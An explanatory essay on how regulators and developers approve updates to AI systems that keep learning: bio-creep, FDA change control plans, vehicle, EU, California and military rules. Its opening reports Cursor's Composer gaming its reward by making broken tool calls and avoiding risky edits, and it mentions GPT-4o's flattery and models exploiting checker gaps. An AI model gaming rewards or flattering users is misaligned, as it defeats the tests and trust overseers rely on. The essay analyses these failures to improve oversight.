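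Training on live use also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor discarded any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. A clarifying question is often the right response, so a reviewer who saw only a few might have found nothing wrong. Cursor's monitoring detected the change in how often the model edited code, and the company altered the reward.

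Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. Their argument applies only to failures that users notice and dislike. GPT-4o's users gave flattering responses a thumbs-up, and a faster release cycle would have reinforced the flattery sooner.

### Forbidding learning in service

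The simplest way to keep a tested version in use is to lock it. Aviation regulators currently come close to requiring this. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes locked systems, which it calls "learned", from "learning" systems, which keep learning in service. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so its designer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA regards this as a research topic and thinks it may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. Designers may collect flight data and retrain a learned system on the ground, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often they can update it.

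In *Finding common ground for airborne machine learning certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the American and European positions from the manufacturers' side. They expect the FAA to begin by approving models that nobody updates after deployment. One early project is a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on models that are trained offline and stay fixed on the aircraft. Under its guidance, EASA will initially accept machine learning only outside the most critical parts of an aircraft's systems.

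EASA (2026) has since proposed guidance on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions, and on systems that operate with no person present. Comments closed in August 2026. Reinforcement learning can take place entirely before release, so guidance on it does not mean EASA would accept a system that keeps learning in flight. The agency is still turning its guidance into rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) mentions a second proposal planned for 2026.

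Locking a model lets a regulator know exactly what it is approving. An expert interviewed for *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* describes approved medical models as "cemented", because nobody could check why a device had changed its answer if it kept learning without human intervention. But a locked model cannot adapt. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls this dilemma the update problem: approving systems that learn exposes patients to risks that develop later, while approving only locked ones limits how much patients can benefit. The case for locking is much stronger for an aircraft, where one failure can kill hundreds of people, than for a fraud detector, because fraudsters change their methods every week.

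### Testing each candidate before it takes effect

A developer can let a copy of the model learn while the version in use stays locked. At intervals, the developer saves the copy as a candidate, tests it, and puts it into use only if it passes. Cursor does this with Composer. This way, the live system always runs a tested version, and engineers can compare it with the previous version or restore the previous version if the new one fails.

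The gate also offers some protection against poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data that a system learns from. It gives the developer a chance to find the damage before it reaches users, while a clean version stays in use. The test cases must come from a source that the attacker cannot influence. Otherwise, the update could be judged against corrupted data. Even a sound test can miss damage that affects only a few inputs, so the developer should also check what enters the training data.

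The main drawbacks are delay and a constant need for new test cases. Testing a candidate also requires correct answers, which can take longer to arrive than any sensible update cycle. GRAIL, a company developing a blood test for early cancer, compares its predictions with diagnoses that doctors make over the following 30 months. A gate that required those diagnoses could not keep up with even yearly updates.

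### Limiting how far the model may move

When a system needs to adapt faster than anyone can test it, the developer can restrict what the learning can change. Suppose a hospital locks its sepsis model and adds a small learned correction that can raise or lower a patient's estimated risk by at most 5 percentage points. If the alarm sounds above 10%, the correction can affect whether it sounds only for patients whom the locked model scores between 5% and 15%. Before release, the hospital can run one test with 5 points subtracted from every patient's score and another with 5 points added. These tests show the fewest and the most alarms that any learned correction could produce for those patients.

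A limit on how far the model's parameters may move gives a much weaker guarantee, because a small change in parameters can reverse the answer in a borderline case. The developer also has to measure the limit from the approved version. If the correction could move 1 point each day from the previous day's value, it could move 30 points in a month. A strict limit makes the system safer but prevents it from adapting to a large change, such as a new disease that the locked model scores badly.

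### Guarding the outputs with a fixed checker

A developer can also let the model change freely but pass its outputs through a program that does not learn. For example, a checker on a drug pump could refuse any dose above a set maximum. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and FAA (2024) lists it among the research supporting its roadmap. Testers can examine a small, fixed program thoroughly once, and its limits hold whatever the model learns.

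The checker can enforce only rules that somebody can write down. A dose below the maximum may still be wrong for the patient, and no simple rule identifies a flattering answer or a pedestrian the camera system has missed. Learning can also change how often the model produces unsafe outputs, and therefore how many get past the checker. If the checker misses 1 unsafe output in 1,000 and the model produces one in every 10,000 uses, 1 use in 10 million ends in an unsafe action. If learning raises the model's rate to 1 in 100, unsafe actions rise to 1 use in 100,000, although the checker has not changed. They may become more frequent still if the model learns from rewards, because it can learn to exploit gaps in the checker, as happened with the gap in Cursor's treatment of broken tool calls. The developer should therefore count the checker's refusals and investigate if they increase.

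Testing saved candidates is the best of these options for most systems, because it turns continuous learning back into a series of updates. But it requires a rule for which candidates pass, and an obvious rule can let the system get steadily worse.

### Bio-creep

Suppose a developer accepts a new version if its accuracy is no more than 1 percentage point below that of the version in use. If accuracy starts at 90% and each update lowers it by 0.8 points, every update is within this non-inferiority margin, but after ten updates accuracy is down to 82%. At Composer's fastest pace of one version every five hours, ten updates would take about two days.

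Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where each new drug may need to be only nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether the same thing could happen to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol approved in advance, a forerunner of the predetermined change control plan, but had not specified what rule the protocol should use.

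The example of ten updates assumes that the developer knows each version's accuracy exactly. In a proper statistical test, the developer would have to show that the loss is below 1 point. If the true loss is 0.8 points and exactly one of the two versions is right in 4% of cases, an update would need about 27,000 test cases to have even a 50% chance of passing. Bio-creep in such small steps is therefore mainly a danger for systems with a lot of data. Wider margins allow larger steps and need fewer test cases.

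Manufacturers can propose worse versions without meaning to. They may simplify a model to make it cheaper, fit it too closely to its training data, or train it on patients who do not resemble later ones. Feng and colleagues add that some manufacturers have a financial reason to make changes that help nobody, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

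### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated a model that classifies patients as having or not having a condition. They measured its sensitivity, the share of affected patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improved on at least one. The team then compared six policies for deciding which versions to approve:

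- Fixed keeps the first version and approves no updates.
- Blind approves every update.
- Reset compares each candidate with the version most recently approved.
- Baseline compares each candidate with the first version.
- BAC, for "bad approval count", compares each candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more risk after a version has proved better than earlier ones.

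The table gives the sensitivity in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse: final version | Candidates rise and fall: final version | Candidates train on growing data: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
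| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the version in use on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched with each new candidate. Each update was acceptable by itself, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved nearly nine such updates on average, and the system lost about 7 points on each measure. Baseline approved only about one, because two updates would have made the system worse than the first version on both measures, and Baseline required an improvement on one.

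A fixed reference also prevents the decline from 90% to 82%. The first update, at 89.2%, still passes, but the second, at 88.4%, fails because it is 1.6 points below the original. Apart from errors in testing, the total loss cannot exceed the 1-point margin, however many updates the developer proposes.

However, comparing every candidate with the first version does not protect later improvements. If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, a candidate at 90.5% still passes, although it would lower accuracy by 4.5 points. This happened in the simulation where candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. Baseline approved about 42 updates and ended at 74.9%, about 5 points below Reset. Reset did well here because the version in use was good and most declines were large enough for its test to reject them.

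BAC avoids both problems by requiring a candidate to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. Comparing the candidate with an early version prevents a slow decline, and comparing it with the best version so far prevents the loss of an improvement.

The policy also accounts for repeated attempts, which give bad candidates more chances to pass by luck. It allows at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, and that part becomes available again once the test leaves the window. If a manufacturer proposes a version every round and divides the allowance evenly, each test has a threshold of roughly 1%.

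### The cost of stricter approval

Stricter approval policies delay good updates. In the simulation with growing data, every policy that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 95% by the end, but the stricter ones took longer. Over the whole period, sensitivity averaged 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies do not greatly reduce the chance of approving good updates. That conclusion is fair when BAC is compared with Reset and Baseline, which averaged only about two points higher, but BAC was far behind Blind.

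Never updating the model was much worse, with a sensitivity of 57.4%. This result exaggerates the disadvantage of locked models, because the first version had trained on only about 20 patients. A company would not normally release such a model, and a model first trained on thousands of patients would gain less from each update.

BABR is meant to reduce the delay by rewarding manufacturers for real improvements, but it made little difference. Even when every candidate was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity was 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC.

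The practical lesson for a system like Composer is to keep several old versions and run them beside each candidate. Jackson and colleagues describe their tests as a check that a new version is not worse than the previous one, but that check alone would allow bio-creep. With a new version every five hours, an unnoticed loss of 0.05 points per version would add up to about 1.7 points in a week. Comparing each candidate with a version from a month earlier would make such a loss much easier to detect.

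### When conditions change

The developer has to run the old versions on current cases, because their original scores may no longer apply. If drift has lowered the first version's accuracy from 90% to 84%, a candidate with 86% is an improvement, though it would seem worse if compared with the original score.

Updates are harder to test when drift changes which version is better. Feng and colleagues simulated candidates that were worse than the version in use on average but better at certain times. BAC, a policy designed to prevent bad approvals, sometimes approved one of these candidates while it was performing well. At the end, sensitivity was 63.3% under BAC, compared with 77.3% for the first version left unchanged. This gap exaggerates the harm because performance rose and fell throughout, but BAC also did worse over the whole period, averaging 68.7% compared with 71.2% without updates.

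*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies policies for approving updates when data shift over time. It also allows for manufacturers who change how they produce candidate updates after seeing earlier results.

No policy in the 2019 study could both limit errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could make a thorough assessment every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. The experts could also replace the reference versions at each assessment, since almost any candidate can meet the standard set by a model that is years out of date.

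## Rules for updates to medical devices, vehicles and general-purpose AI models

American rules for medical devices already divide the work similarly. The regulator's experts review a manufacturer's plan for future updates once, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without asking again. Authorities responsible for cars and general-purpose AI models have made different choices about which changes need a new review, what the developer must test, who decides whether an update can go ahead, and what happens after release.

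### The predetermined change control plan

Medical devices that need review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reach the market by three main routes. A manufacturer can file a 510(k) application to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. CRS's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, explains that under this system the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another application. Retraining can easily be such a change, so a manufacturer that retrains its model every three months could need four applications a year.

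In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to make some changes to a medical device without a new application if the changes follow a predetermined change control plan. The plan is approved with the device and specifies which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will test each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for a device with AI have three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. These recommendations are not binding. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in the newer edition.

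The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. FDA recommends limiting these to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, or improving results for a group of patients the device already serves but for whom data used to be scarce. It might also let the device accept images from another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version or some will get their own.

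A plan can even include changes that the software makes to itself, which would let it learn while in use. FDA will consider such plans but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries on what the software can change. Devices on the market are generally locked, though, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after release.

In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The test data should come from patients the model has not trained on, generally at different hospitals, and the developers should not have access to the data. A manufacturer that plans to use a test set more than once has to explain how it will avoid learning too much about that set. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, to guard against bio-creep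 and the loss of later improvements. It also checks that the update has not damaged functions that were not supposed to change. FDA does not set a general margin or sample size. The manufacturer proposes these, and the agency reviews them with the rest of the plan.

If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable" failure. If the manufacturer investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, it can repeat the test. This is reasonable if, for example, someone mislabelled the test images. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for such a cause, and each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

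For the release itself, the protocol covers how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor the new version and, where possible, return to the old one. FDA asks manufacturers whether users can refuse an update. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell people if their results change in a way that matters, for example if the new version finds a tumour in a scan the old one had cleared. FDA lets the manufacturer decide this in its plan.

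In the impact assessment, the third part of the plan, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. It has to discuss how one change affects another, because individually harmless updates can cause harm when combined.

Once FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer decides whether each update satisfies it. The manufacturer keeps the test results in its own records and does not have to wait for FDA to reply. If it later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has already made, but FDA does not intend to judge them again. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the device classed as "adulterated and misbranded", which allows FDA to seize it or go to court to stop its sale. Changing the plan will generally require a new application.

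Another rule prevents unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for other companies. A competitor that wants to show its new device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare its device with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

### A change inside the plan and one outside it

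FDA illustrates the difference with a hypothetical device for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the start of a dangerous instability. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the retrained model's sensitivity to real episodes stays within a fixed non-inferiority margin of the original device's, though FDA leaves the numbers blank.

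Suppose the original device detects 900 of 1,000 episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. After retraining, false alarms fall by 40%. The new version detects 25 episodes that the old one missed but misses 35 that the old one detected, so measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%. With 1,000 episodes, the 95% interval for the true change runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.5. Even a loss of 2.5 points is within the margin, so the manufacturer can update the labelling, inform users and release the new version without a new application.

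With the same measured loss on only 200 episodes, the update would fail, so the plan also has to provide for enough test cases.

In FDA's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms as before, but it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but it needs a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Predictions also carry risks that the old alarm did not. Staff can check an alarm about a patient's present state by examining the patient. If they act on a prediction, they may treat someone who would have remained stable, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the prediction was right.

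This update would have fallen outside the plan even without the new claim, because it did not reduce false alarms. But the example shows that retraining for one purpose can produce an unplanned ability. Retraining could equally remove an ability, and the manufacturer would be less likely to notice a loss it had not thought to test for.

A change on the list can still fall outside the plan. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings so that it works better for patients with a particular condition, but then has to use a different method from the one in its protocol to establish the correct answers. The manufacturer must then submit a new application, however good the results are, because a different method could make the same model look better or worse, and FDA has reviewed only the original one.

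### How many devices have plans, and how one has worked

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 of the 794 devices with AI that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile because together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined, even though FDA published its final guidance in December 2024. The two teams probably chose their devices or recognised plans in different ways.

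It is unclear why few AI-enabled devices have predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek's team found plans among both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers and suspects there are unidentified barriers. Paperwork may be one. Baumhardt notes that a manufacturer can use a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a company's own device, to revise an existing plan but not to obtain its first. Some manufacturers may also not intend to update their models often enough to make a plan worthwhile.

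Outsiders cannot always see what a plan allows. Of the 43 plans, 90% had a public list of changes, but only 72% also had public information on the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn about updates. Where manufacturers explained how they would inform users, 70% planned to change the labelling or instructions, 33% to show a notice in the software and 30% to write to users directly. A doctor who has used a device for years is unlikely to reread its instructions, so a notice on the screen would probably reach more people.

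Published results of updates made under a plan are rarer still. One example concerns Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA authorized it in 2024. The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, which adds a model that uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these values is missing, the software uses only the first version.

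The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The old version detected 34 of them and the new one 37, while false positives fell from 29 to 26. The versions disagreed on 10 patients, so the update must have corrected 8 errors and introduced 2. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

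Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a McNemar test with a p-value of 1.00. They seem to have tested whether the two versions labelled equally many patients as having the disease. Both labelled 63, so the p-value had to be 1.00. That comparison cannot show whether one version is right more often than the other. They do acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant.

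The team says the plan had fixed the non-inferiority margin in advance at 10 percentage points. The first version detected 41% of the patients with the disease, so a new version that detected only 32% would have been within the margin, although it would miss more than a fifth of the patients the first version found. The actual update did much better, with a 95% interval for the change in sensitivity that ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

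The same 300 patients had also been used to validate the first version. Like any reused test set, they will give weaker evidence if every later version is judged on them too. Both versions detected only about 12% of patients who had the disease but still had good lung capacity, so the update did not fix the main weakness. Some of the team work for the manufacturer. Their study shows that a company can make a cautious update under a plan and compare it openly with the old version, but not that patients are better off.

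The regulator may not notice if a device slowly loses accuracy after release. *AEGIS* explains that FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a decline because nobody has to report it. Sudden faults are more visible. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 devices with AI. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These figures show that FDA's ordinary review misses some faults that emerge soon afterwards, so even sending every update through that review would not catch them all. Few of the devices had plans, so the figures cannot show whether plans make devices safer.

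### Vehicles

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including Japan and the members of the European Union, have an authority approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 156 covers later changes to the vehicle's software by the manufacturer. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to identify, test, document and distribute updates. The certificate is valid for up to three years.

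For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the change affects a system the authority approved, or adds or alters a function. If the change affects the approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the old approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update and record its reasons. Each approved system can carry a software identification number, which the manufacturer changes when an update affects the approval. An inspector can then check whether a car is running a version the authority knows about.

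Regulation 156 also sets conditions for updates sent over the air. The car must have enough power to complete the installation, and the owner must receive information about the update beforehand. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules handle failed installations well, but an update that installs correctly and causes a pedestrian detector to miss more children would still meet all of them.

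Catching such a regression depends on the manufacturer's own tests and on the separate regulation for the system concerned. UN Regulation 152, for instance, covers automatic emergency braking and includes test-track trials with a dummy pedestrian. These trials check only a handful of situations, so a retrained detector could pass them and still be worse than the old version at detecting pedestrians in fog or small children in dark clothing.

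The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and can release updates without prior approval. The regulator, NHTSA, intervenes afterwards. If a manufacturer determines that a car has a safety defect, it must notify the agency within five working days and repair the defect free of charge. The repair for a modern car is often another software update, which can be installed before most owners have read the recall letter.

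Tesla issued such a recall in October 2021. After it released a new version of its driver-assistance software to cars in a test programme, some of them began to give false collision warnings or brake for no reason. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and soon sent out a corrected one. It then filed a recall for nearly 12,000 cars, although it had already fixed almost all of them. The recall mainly put the fault on record and gave the regulator a way to follow up.

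Follow-up also mattered in a larger case. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent them an update with additional warnings. Four months later, after crashes in cars that already had the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. As with Waymo's school-bus correction, the regulator had to assess the update after it was in use. NHTSA also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

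### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that an update requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

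Changes need no new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation, even when the system learns in service. Suppose the documentation for a hospital's sepsis model provides for monthly retraining, specifies the data to be used and limits how much the results can change. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment, but using the model for children would need one if the provider had assessed it only for adults.

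The Act does not specify how detailed such advance descriptions must be. Nearly every update would be exempt if a provider only had to write that it will retrain the model on new data, but almost none would be if it had to predict the exact performance of each version. European medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a manufacturer may have to decide separately under each law whether the same update counts as a major change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the American plan the most developed example to draw on.

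The provider carries out the assessment itself for most uses the Act lists as high-risk. If a product already needs an outside examination, as many medical devices do, an independent organisation called a notified body checks it. After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must also guard against biased feedback loops.

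None of this has been tested in practice yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### General-purpose AI models

Neither the EU nor California requires official approval before a general-purpose model is released or updated. Their rules require developers to assess certain models and disclose the results, and an update matters under these rules when it makes the earlier assessment out of date.

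The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds, which can happen because of further training, new tools, more computing time per answer or a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the developer must complete the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

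This trigger depends on whether the old evidence still applies, so it suits learning systems better than a list of technical changes would. But the developer decides whether the evidence still applies. OpenAI expected its flattering GPT-4o update to be a fairly subtle change, so it did not announce the update in advance. A developer that made the same mistake about a risk covered by the code would conclude that the old report still applied.

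The European Commission's guidelines use a simpler measure when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. The modifying company takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check but a poor predictor of how the modified model will behave, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation and can still weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

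California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

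SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", but the law sets no threshold itself. The public can compare the developer's criterion with what it does, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. But a developer can write a criterion that few updates will meet.

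Developers' own rules have mostly used capability to decide when a model needs a new assessment. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, since replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant a fourfold increase in effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently the developer uses it. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, so small updates were covered even if none reached the threshold alone.

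OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covered any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a level of dangerous capability that the company's existing safeguards did not address. It gave the example of small updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A developer has to test an update to know whether it has made such a gain, so the practical answer is to run a short set of tests on every update and the full set when the short one shows a marked change.

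A trigger based on capability would also miss an update that makes a model less careful but no more capable. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is an example. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions.

The table shows how the main rules compare.

| Rules | Change that triggers a new review | What the developer tests | Who decides | After release |
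|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for a device with a plan | A significant change outside the plan, or tested differently | The plan's criteria, against the original and latest versions | FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer judges each update | Monitoring, new labelling, recalls |
| UN Regulation 156 | One that affects an approved vehicle system | Safe installation, and the rules for that system | The authority for such changes, otherwise the manufacturer | Records and checks of the update system |
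| US vehicle law | None | Compliance with federal safety standards | The manufacturer | Recalls and investigations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification not determined in advance | The Act's requirements again | The provider or a notified body | Monitoring and incident reports |
| EU code of practice | One that undermines the earlier risk assessment | Systemic risks, before the change goes out | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Updated reports and incident reports |
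| California's SB 53 | A substantial modification, as the developer defines it | What the developer's own framework requires | The developer | Incident reports and penalties |

### Approval in advance

Approving changes in advance lets useful corrections reach people sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for a society of surgeons, warns that without such plans, repeated applications could delay improvements. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that under the earlier rules, an improvement like theirs could have taken years to reach patients. The society and Tahamtani-Omran's group both have an interest in faster updates, but the delay is real, and it harms patients who go undiagnosed in the meantime as much as a faulty update would.

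Whether a separate review is worth the delay depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad update. Suppose a good update to a diagnostic device would find 10 more patients a month, and the review would take five months. Waiting for the review would mean 50 fewer diagnoses. Suppose a bad update would miss 20 more patients a month, and the manufacturer would take six months to notice. Skipping the review would mean 120 fewer diagnoses. Even if the review caught every bad update, skipping it would find more patients overall as long as fewer than about 29% of updates were bad. If the manufacturer took three years to notice, a bad update would mean 720 fewer diagnoses, and that threshold would fall to about 6%.

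These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that advance approval works only as well as the monitoring after release. Monitoring seems to be the weakest part of the American system, because a gradual loss of accuracy may never appear in the FDA's database.

Critics of approval in advance can also object that the regulator judges an update before it exists. It reviews a list of intended changes and a set of tests, and both depend on what the manufacturer foresaw. A reviewer with the finished model could ask about an odd result that the plan did not mention. FDA addresses this by keeping plans narrow, which worked in the intensive-care example because the manufacturer had to return to the agency about the unplanned ability. But that manufacturer had noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it. Manufacturers would not want to advertise an unplanned loss of ability, so only the plan's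 tests or harm to patients would reveal it.

Narrow plans are also less useful, which may be one reason so few manufacturers have them. A plan that covered every change a developer might want to make in the next three years would avoid more applications, but the regulator would know much less about what it was approving. The EU will face the same choice when it settles how detailed a provider's advance description must be.

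A plan also relies on the manufacturer's honesty, because the same company collects the test data, runs the tests, decides whether a failure was "unresolvable" and keeps the results. A series of small decisions that all favour release is more likely than falsification, which few companies would risk given the legal penalties. The company might propose a generous margin, reuse a familiar test set, or find a reason to repeat a test that went badly. Each decision can be defensible by itself, and FDA sees only those that the manufacturer wrote into the plan beforehand.

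Regulators could reduce this danger without reviewing every update separately again. They could require the manufacturer to submit its test results, including any failed attempts, on the day of release, and to publish the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An independent laboratory could hold a sealed set of test cases and report only whether the update passed. Both measures would add days or weeks, whereas a new application can take months.

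With these additions, approval in advance suits a device that does one measurable job, such as detecting a disease in a scan, because the manufacturer can say what should improve, what must not get worse and how many cases are needed to check. It suits general-purpose models much less well, because nobody can list the behaviours that an update to a chatbot might change. For those models, an outside evaluator should be able to examine the updated version itself before release, even when the developer considers the update too small to matter.

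## Rules for updates to military systems and weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials above a US armed service to approve an autonomous weapon before the service puts it into operational use. A test office outside the service sets the standards for testing later changes. The Trump administration has since renamed the department the Department of War.

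The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that searches an area for tanks and picks one to hit is autonomous, while a drone that homes in on the tank its operator marked is semi-autonomous. Neither kind of weapon has to contain a learned model, but recognising a tank in a camera image is a typical task for such a model.

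### When a modified weapon needs a new approval

A new autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development begins and again before fielding. The department's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief for the second. At the second review, they must confirm that tests covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

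The Department of Defense requires a modified version of an approved weapon to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, "so as to fall outside the scope" of the approval. The department sets no threshold for "substantially", so much depends on how broadly officials worded the first approval. For example, updating a drone for use in towns would clearly require a new review if officials had approved it for attacking armoured vehicles in open desert, but might not if they had approved it for attacking military vehicles anywhere.

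Retraining is harder to classify. A target recogniser that keeps its design and trains on more pictures could be considered to use the same algorithm. But the trained parameters could also count as part of the algorithm, because they determine what the weapon attacks. The second interpretation reflects the risk better, because even a new random seed can change what a model does with unusual pictures. However, it could require three very busy department officials to review every retraining, and they would struggle to keep up with monthly updates.

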